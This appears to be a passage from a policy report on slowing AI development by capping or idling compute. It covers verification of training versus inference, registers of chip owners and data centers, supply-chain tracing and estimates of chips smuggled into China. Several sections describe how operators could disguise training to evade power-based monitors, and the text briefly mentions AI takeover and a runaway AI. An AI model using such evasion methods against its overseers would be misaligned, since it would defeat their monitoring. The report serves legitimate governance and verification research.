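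*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail how this would work. A company would log every job, recording who ran it, on which chips and for how long, and what code, model or data it used. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as not making AI more capable.

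In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. In a blog post presenting the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

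Such a cap also allows more research compute as a company grows. If the company in the example cut research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute while its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its research compute would return to the original level in about 19 months.

Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown short of shutting off the chips depends on this kind of accounting, even if its rules never mention compute. A company can always cheat by misdescribing the jobs that auditors see or by running forbidden jobs where they can't see them. If a rule made companies wait some months before using a new model in their own research, auditors would have to confirm that no internal job runs the model, that researchers aren't using it through customer accounts, and that no chips are missing from the records. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favors combining such a delay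 with a cap on AI R&D compute, since the cap works immediately and the delay lasts longer.

Lifland wants governments to slow research as well as large training runs. If they delayed only the training runs, better methods would pile up unused. AI could then advance in a burst once the runs went ahead, or China could steal the methods in the meantime.

The weak point of restricting what chips do is deciding what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say they think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to capture exactly which work speeds up AI. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work through. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave no room for safety research or public access.

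Dean and Larsen concede that companies with a strong motive to cheat could defeat their basic method. With tougher auditing, they think the error could be about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, auditors could enforce a 15 percent cap reasonably well but not a cut as deep as Buterin's. A 90 percent cut would reduce the example company's research to 6.4 percent of its total compute, barely more than the error.

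Anthropic has voluntarily begun some of this reporting. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor such figures.

### How an inspector could tell training from inference

Auditors who work inside a cooperative company can start from its logs. Rival governments would want evidence that the logs are true. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could get it for jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to answer four questions:

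- Did each declared job run as described?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centers do anything else?
- Does anyone have undeclared data centers?

Anyone cheating will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect, so the weakest answer to these four questions determines how well the system works. A shutdown also raises the question of undeclared sites, but it largely avoids the other three.

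Training and inference look different from outside. In ordinary large-scale training, the site's power draw rises and falls as the chips alternate between processing data and exchanging updates. Inference handles separate requests, usually on small groups of chips, and sends out little more than text.

Baker and colleagues regard such signatures as useful but too coarse, because a power meter might show that a site is training something without showing whether the rules allow it. They propose that operators declare their jobs and that inspectors rerun random pieces of those jobs on chips they trust. Sensors would estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the chips used more power than the declared jobs needed, or the jobs ran suspiciously slowly, the site was probably also running undeclared jobs.

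Rerunning a job rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because small rounding differences build up. *DiFR* (2025) presents a way to check inference despite this. The inspector measures how much honest runs differ and flags only results outside that range.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | How it could expose forbidden training | Main difficulty |
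|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code, models and data they use | Skilled attackers can probably defeat today's features |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power and other sensors | Measurements reveal more work than the operator declared | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
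| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another or reveal something by mistake | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources and intercept communications | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

### What inspectors could use now

The layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would have many potential witnesses. That advantage will shrink as companies automate AI research.

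AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) relies on people the most. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and job logs. This could expose each country's companies' trade secrets to its main rival, but the essay argues that both governments can already steal most of them.

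A simpler physical measure is to slow the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could send text to users but could not efficiently join a large training run. It could still train a smaller model by itself.

Methods that use power signals have advanced quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that classifiers could recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguised their work. Researchers have since run several such tests.

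- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and a detector built to resist evasion caught at least 99 percent of it for three of them.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a detector what permitted work looks like and had it flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training took turns with declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording the permitted work, the detector could miss later training without any sign of a fault.
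- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of a whole data center. Operators could hide training by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of these runs over a day. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well.

These results make crude cheating look hard and expensive. They are weaker evidence about a government with years to prepare, because the experiments covered only single chips or simulated sites and a handful of disguises. False alarms could also be a problem. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own detector, would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would have to look for patterns across many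 chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) is more pessimistic about power meters, concluding that without other sensors on site, even an inspector who can also rerun declared jobs makes limited progress in bounding the amount of hidden work.

Other tools are still in development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a response came from a particular model. Such a proof could support an inference-only rule, but it would not show what else the chips had done.

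Chips that reliably count their own operations are further away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread use. Replacing older hardware would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate a cost of $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

### Compared with a shutdown

Inspectors can verify a shutdown from a power reading alone, because a site that is switched off runs no jobs. If the site stays on, they have to account for its jobs and decide which ones the rules allow.

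Restricting what chips do requires more trust than switching them off. Inspectors can confirm that a site is idle without seeing any code or models, but to check what running chips are doing, they need either access to company secrets or equipment that both sides trust not to spy or fail. A country that restricts only its own companies avoids much of this difficulty, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start that way and expand to an international agreement later.

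**How soon it could start.** A willing company could start publishing its allocation almost immediately, and inspectors could enter AI companies as soon as governments agreed to let them. Verification that withstands a determined state without exposing secrets is probably years away. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) therefore expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centers to reopen. On that view, the two approaches are successive stages, and work on verification shortens the expensive shutdown.

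The strongest argument for restriction is that users would lose less. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so people could get more from existing models while new ones arrived more slowly. A 90 percent cut in compute would take away most of the services they already use.

### What supporters of a shutdown can reply

Permitted inference can advance AI research. When AI agents write code, design experiments or generate training data, the chips are running a finished model. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, and much of the work of improving a model can therefore look like ordinary use. Dean and Larsen count a company's own inference as capabilities research when it serves that purpose. But Lifland points out that researchers could also use models sold to the public, including those of other companies.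 An inspector would then need to know who requested an answer and how they used it.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that an inference-only rule is easier to check than one that permits some training, but warns against relying on it too heavily. Limiting the size of training runs would let some training continue but is probably harder to verify. Under a shutdown, idle sites would need neither kind of check.

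Leaving large data centers running could also help a developer who has a small hidden one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could discover better methods in secret and then use them in large-scale training on monitored chips. Inspectors might review that training for suspicious new methods, but they would have to recognize the methods. If the large sites were switched off, the developer would have nowhere to do the large-scale training.

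Restricting what chips do also addresses only one of Buterin's two reasons for wanting a cut in compute. Limiting research could give people time to prepare for dangerous AI, but it would do little against a runaway AI that was already operating. That AI would be running as inference, which gets more chips under Dean and Larsen's plan.

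## How much AI compute sits in large, identifiable data centers

To switch chips off or limit what they do, a government has to know who owns them and which sites they are in, and have some authority over those sites. It can easily have one of these without the others. Satellite images of Stargate Abilene, a large data center in Texas, are public, but several companies share control of it. According to Epoch AI, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the machines. Analysts can estimate how many chips Google owns from its suppliers' accounts without knowing where any of the chips are.

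### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimated from sales, not buildings, that five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of that compute, regularly tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud and internet customers, which is usually about half. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the companies using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then compares the result with what each company spends on equipment and buildings. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11 to 13 percent because the lower figure would have meant that Meta spent a smaller part of its budget with Nvidia in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI capacity.

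Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less for chips than other buyers, so they get slightly more chips for each dollar. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centers. Google's TPUs provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That makes Google the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

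The five companies' combined share, which matters most for a pause, is known more reliably than the split between them. Nvidia's disclosures limit how far the combined figure can be wrong, and the analysts' figures for single companies mostly date from 2024 and early 2025.

The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024, but it may not keep rising. Nvidia said its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its compute, has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs. Epoch AI calculates that the gigawatt of TPUs due for delivery in 2026 would be roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, that is about 1.4 million H100e, more than any company outside the five owned at the end of 2025.

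CoreWeave was probably the sixth-largest owner then, with about 852,000 H100e. It is the biggest of the neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, which it labels "Other". Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of it. Some run "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote to give their countries their own AI capacity. Nvidia earned 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue from such projects, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. "Other" also includes Tesla, which reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100 chips for training, and probably most of the chips smuggled into China.

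The table shows how many owners would have to idle their chips to achieve a 90 percent cut. It assumes a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that each listed owner idles all of its chips.

| Owners who idle their chips | Share of world compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | 71% |
| Chinese companies | 5% | 76% |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 80% |
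| xAI | 3% | 83% |
| Tesla | under 1% | 84% |
| The next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe | at most 4% | at most 88% |

The last row uses an outside estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that the company was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. Even with all 15 included, the cut falls at least two percentage points short. The missing 400,000 H100e or more would have to come from still smaller neoclouds, sovereign projects elsewhere, universities, government laboratories and ordinary companies.

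Idling 80 percent of the world's AI compute would require the cooperation of six American companies and the Chinese government. Reaching 90 percent would require dozens more owners, many of whom don't appear on any public list. If China stayed out, all other owners together would have to idle about 95 percent of their chips.

An order addressed to AI developers instead of chip owners would achieve much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 30 percent of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs, so if those two stopped work, the cloud companies could rent the same chips to somebody else.

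### Finding the sites

Even with a complete list of owners, inspectors would still need the data centers' addresses. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news stories, social media and commercial databases, then looks for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found a group of large buildings and identified them as Amazon's because the buildings matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

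From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together distinguish it: rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Cooling is the most useful of these because it also indicates the size of the site. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it can estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. Two further steps lead to the number of chips:

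IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling. The overhead exists because the cooling units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Product specifications suggest that such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, though, and Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin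 for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and their power. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

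Estimating a site's chips from its power is less certain. Unless the owner discloses its hardware, Epoch AI assumes the site holds whatever chips the owner was buying about three months earlier. Its estimates of the chips at each site therefore depend partly on its estimates of which chips each company owns, so neither set is a fully independent check on the other.

Epoch AI's database of large data centers covers a quickly growing share of the world's AI compute. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it started with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or 15 percent of the world's compute. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and covered 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At the end of November it had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and on December 3 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent. The share rose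 only two points after September because the world's compute was growing too, probably by about a fifth in those months, and the compute in the database had to grow as much just to keep its share constant.

The 46 percent figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Both the compute at known sites and the world total are estimates.

Compute is concentrated within the database too. Its five largest sites are Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Together they hold about 4.9 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the extrapolated world stock. A pause could begin with these five sites, but it would need to include far more to cover close to 90 percent of compute.

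Governments could probably find much more than 46 percent. Epoch AI works mainly from public sources and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, while a government could also demand sales records, tax filings and grid connection agreements. Sites with few visible signs would be harder to find. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of compute. It also can't apply its cooling model to Amazon's standard buildings, which show no obvious fans from above and can each hold tens of thousands of chips. A state hiding a cluster could copy that design, although it will become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space.

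### How small a site the register must reach

The 90 percent target also depends on how much compute sits in small data centers, and no public source gives the full distribution of sizes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, compiled from public reports. To be included, the AI chips on a single campus needed at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest system at the time. In March 2025 the fastest was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the cutoff was 2,000 H100e.

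Pilz and colleagues expected the vast majority of AI chips to be in systems that qualified for their dataset. If they are right, a register of systems down to 2,000 H100e might come close to the target. But this was their judgment, and the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the capacity they were looking for; it covered 43 percent of Meta's and none of Apple's. Companies like to announce their largest systems and have little reason to announce the others, so the dataset probably makes compute look more concentrated than it is. The first Colossus alone made up more than a sixth of the dataset.

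A simple model shows how much depends on the missing small sites. Suppose that every time the minimum size halves, the number of sites above it grows by roughly the same factor, 2ᵃ. This pattern is called a power law, and it approximately describes the sizes of cities, among other things. The share of compute in sites below a given size is then:

share = (size ÷ size of the largest site)¹⁻ᵃ

A register that covers 90 percent of AI compute can omit the smallest sites, provided they hold no more than 10 percent combined. In the table, the largest site is Colossus 2, at about 1.5 million H100e, and the assumed world stock is 50 million H100e.

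| Growth in the number of sites when the minimum size halves | Share held by the 99 largest sites | Smallest site needed for 90% | Sites on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41-fold | 75% | 15,000 H100e | 300 |
| 1.52-fold | 67% | 4,700 H100e | 700 |
| 1.62-fold | 59% | 700 H100e | 3,100 |
| 1.74-fold | 47% | 15 H100e | 85,000 |

Small differences in the first column greatly change what officials would have to register. In the top row, they could list every site they need in a few pages. In the bottom row, they would have to register pairs of servers in back rooms, a size almost exactly at the 16 H100e threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

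Epoch AI's 99 sites can't all be among the world's 99 largest, because the database omits most older sites and accepts smaller ones outside the United States for geographic balance. The 99 largest must therefore hold more than the 46 percent share held by Epoch AI's sites. A share of 46 percent would point to the bottom row, so a larger share makes the middle rows more plausible. If those rows are right, a register would have to cover sites down to somewhere between 700 and 5,000 H100e and would have roughly 700 to 3,000 entries. These estimates are rough because the real distribution may not follow a power law and the 46 percent figure is very uncertain.

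Sites in that range draw about 1 to 7 megawatts of IT power with H100 chips and about half as much with newer ones. That is far below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI starts to worry about gaps, so satellite images alone could not fill the register.

Owners could instead report much of this compute themselves. The five hyperscalers know where their chips are, including those in small buildings, and complete lists from them would put 71 percent of the world's compute on the register, regardless of site size. To bring the total to 90 percent, the remaining owners would have to report 19 of their 29 percentage points, or about two-thirds of what they hold. Small sites are therefore a problem mainly with neoclouds, universities and other minor owners.

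Satellite images would then be a way to check whether anyone had left a large site off their list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using them alongside other methods for this kind of independent verification in future AI agreements.

### What outsiders could establish about a Chinese site

Outside observers have less information about AI clusters in China. Pilz and colleagues found that official announcements often omit the type and number of chips, and that some computing zones publish one total for several campuses. China stopped submitting its machines to the main international ranking of supercomputers in 2022. After public reports cited Chinese web pages, some of those pages lost their content or started to carry malware, so Pilz and colleagues did not publish their search methods for China.

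In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to test how much outsiders can learn. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings. One zone had very few cooling towers, so they concluded its buildings probably did not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense rooftop cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

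The images also showed which buildings were running, because vapor rose from a cooling tower at one of them and moving fans left colored smears in some pictures. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and finds the first building operating by June 2025, so anyone watching the site would have had about 20 months' warning.

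Epoch AI mostly infers what is inside the buildings. It assumes that 76 percent of the racks are full, the reported rate for the whole development zone, which reduces the estimated power of the three running buildings to 170 megawatts. It infers the chips from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened, which gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. At about 0.76 H100e per 910C, the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

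The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip type. At the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate Abilene, 170 megawatts of newer Nvidia chips would provide about 210,000 H100e. Huawei has little reason to fill its flagship site with a competitor's chips, but a Chinese cloud company might install smuggled Nvidia chips in a building that looked the same from above. Satellite images also can't show who uses the chips or whether they are training a model.

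These errors hardly matter for Buterin's target, because Horinger holds less than 0.3 percent of the world's compute even at the top of the interval. They matter far more to MIRI, which cares about absolute numbers of chips, because 141,000 H100e could train a much more capable model than 36,000.

Horinger is also a large site by Chinese standards. After a broad search of China's main data center regions, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. If all three are about the same size, they hold at most a quarter of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Most Chinese compute would then be in smaller sites, and a register in China would have to include smaller sites than one in the United States would. Alternatively, the search may have missed some large sites, since not all of them are easy to recognize. The Star's *China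 goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou province, as a group of European-style buildings with a clock tower.

### Who could act on a site

An outside observer can see the fans running at the Horinger data center, but only the Chinese government could make Huawei shut it down without using force. At other sites, authority may be split between the chip owner's home government and the government of the country where the chips are.

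The US government has the most authority over AI compute, by both ownership and location. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla are all American, and together they owned about 79 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By location, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025, and China had 15 percent. If the dataset was representative, the two governments had jurisdiction over about 90 percent of the computing performance of large AI systems. This supports MIRI's plan to start with those two countries, but it leaves no room for exemptions, and other countries' share may have grown since.

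American companies also build data centers abroad, where the US government could order the company to stop and the host government could cut the power. If the two governments disagreed, the company would face contradictory orders. The owner of some other sites is unclear. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia ranked fifth in the world by IT power, at 473 megawatts, in a late November 2026 version of Epoch AI's list. The list named an owner for each of the four larger sites but not for this one. Unless an American company owns the chips there, idling them would probably depend on Malaysia's consent.

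## Tracing chips from factory to data center

Inspectors who search for buildings may find a site such as DayOne Nusajaya without learning whose chips are in it. They could also start at the factory and follow each chip to its destination. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors doing both but relying mainly on tracing chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips, while the data centers that hold AI chips are a small fraction of the tens of thousands worldwide. A state could also hide a cluster among ordinary computers or spread it over several sites.

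### From silicon to server

A chip leaves records at every step on its way to a data center. The numbers of firms in the last four rows are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Step | Who keeps what record | Firms | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The factory logs each silicon wafer and the working processors cut from it | TSMC for almost all, SMIC for most of Huawei's | Staff record working processors as defective |
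| High-bandwidth memory | The memory maker logs the stacks it ships | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | A customer diverts stacks to another product |
| Advanced packaging | The plant counts and tests finished chips | A handful, led by TSMC | Rejected chips leave for scrapping and never arrive |
| Server assembly | The assembler matches chip serial numbers to servers | Dozens, including Supermicro, Dell and Asus | Spare chips go missing |
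| Distribution | The seller keeps invoices, shipping papers and export declarations | Hundreds | A front company poses as the customer |
| Purchase | The buyer keeps contracts and accounts | Thousands | The buyer resells the chips or is a shell company |
| Installation | The site operator keeps an inventory | Thousands | Chips leave for repair or scrapping |

Packaging is the best place to start counting, because the processor and its memory become a usable chip only when the plant mounts them side by side on a common base. Inspectors can also check the count against the memory supply. Each H100 needs five stacks of memory, so if a plant left 100,000 H100s off its books, 500,000 stacks would be unaccounted for.

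Huawei's chips mostly come from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose records only the Chinese government could open to inspectors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month to make millions of Ascend processors. Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and still 11 times as much in 2028. For the next year or two, inspectors could therefore learn more about Huawei's output from memory deliveries than from wafers.

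### Where the trail breaks

The largest known break in the chain came after the servers were assembled. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling servers with $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China through brokers. The paperwork showed a real seller and a real buyer, but according to the indictment, the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which collects such cases, notes that the indictment became public long after the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer.

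Inspecting an order doesn't guarantee that the chips will stay where they were installed. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the order's 2,400 chips as allegedly diverted.

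Resale can make chips hard to trace even when no one commits fraud. A cloud company that upgrades its servers may sell the old ones, and it has no reason to tell the manufacturer who bought them unless export rules or its contract require it to. Selling chips that the United States has restricted is legal in China. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering them on online marketplaces, and one vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

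Repairs cause smaller errors, but many of them. If a manufacturer replaces a faulty chip and nobody links the two serial numbers, the register may list a chip that no longer exists and omit its replacement. When a chip is scrapped, officials often have only the recycler's statement that it no longer works.

### Mass balance

Mass balance is a way to estimate how many chips have gone astray without knowing where they went. Inspectors start with all the chips made and subtract those they can account for:

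missing chips = packaged − failed before sale − retired − verified at known sites

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia missed. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. The number of chips to account for may also have grown. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports documents showing $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, nearly three times the value of the hardware it was known to have imported by November 2025.

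Small errors become a problem when the same calculation covers the whole world. Suppose packaging plants report 20 million chips, roughly the real total in late 2025. The other figures below are invented, and the last column assumes each entry could be off by 2 percent.

| Entry | Chips | Error at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged | 20,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Failed before sale | 600,000 | 12,000 |
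| Retired | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Verified at known sites | 18,000,000 | 360,000 |
| **Missing** | **400,000** | **about 540,000** |

The combined error assumes that the four errors are independent and partly cancel. If all four were in the same direction, the total would be nearly 800,000 chips. In either case, the 400,000 missing chips could be a hidden stockpile or just a bookkeeping error. MIRI's example of a dangerous unmonitored cluster had 50,000 chips, less than a tenth of the combined error. To reduce that error to 50,000 chips, inspectors would need every entry to be accurate to within about 0.2 percent.

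Retirements may be the worst-documented entry. If owners throw chips away without telling anyone, a 30 percent error in that entry is plausible, and it would add 300,000 by itself.

Chips are easier to account for than the powders and liquids that nuclear inspectors measure with the same method, because chips can be counted individually and have serial numbers. If the packaging plants hand over complete lists, inspectors can compare them with the register to see which chips are missing and who last had them. They may be able to trace most of a 400,000-chip gap to a few hundred companies. The list of missing chips would still include many false alarms, since paperwork errors for 1 percent of 20 million chips would produce 200,000 entries to investigate.

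Frequent balances also help detect missing new chips. If factories packaged 500,000 chips in a month, errors of 2 percent in both production and verified deliveries would give a combined error of about 14,000, so a missing batch of 50,000 would stand out. A thief could still take 5,000 a month without being noticed and have 120,000 after two years. Serial numbers are the best defense against that too, because each month's missing chips would stay on the list.

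A balance should also treat each chip model separately, because a single worldwide total would hide which models are missing. By Epoch AI's conversion, 100,000 missing B200s, a recent Nvidia model, equal about 250,000 H100e, while 100,000 missing A100s equal only about 32,000.

### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's compute. Epoch based its estimate on two calculations, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

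For the first, Epoch AI listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. They range from six chips carried by a college student to the Supermicro case, and total about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of that. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

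The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that the authorities and the press catch. If they catch 80 percent, the true amount is 1.25 times the detected amount, and if they catch 10 percent, it is ten times. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. Because nobody has measured the rate for chips, Epoch AI relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are about 25 and 33 percent. This calculation gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled.

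The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The product ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips, using both low ends, to 1.8 million, using both high ends. Epoch AI also allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and never appear on the market. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

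Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two calculations, which narrows the range because a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. This would be fully justified if the errors were independent, but both calculations use some of the same cases and news reports, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the published range.

Other estimates overlap with this one but give it little independent support. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI borrowed their method for the market in China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from their figure and reached a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. It had raised its estimate for 2025 alone by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, because of a single case, the Supermicro indictment.

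Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing its chips and that the supply chain had "sources of leakages", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). It is unclear whether smuggling grew in 2026, because the US formally loosened its controls while investigators disrupted several large operations.

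If all 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips had stayed on during a 90 percent cut at the end of 2025, they would have used up a third of the residual compute, or four-fifths at the top of Epoch AI's range. However, Chinese officials may still be able to find chips that American officials have lost track of. If China joined a pause, it could order the holders to register the chips, and they would have little to fear under Chinese law for having bought them. If China refused, its legally bought and domestically made chips would stay on too, and those are a bigger problem. For a pause, the smuggling estimate mainly measures how often sales records give the wrong location.

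### Three ways to count China's compute

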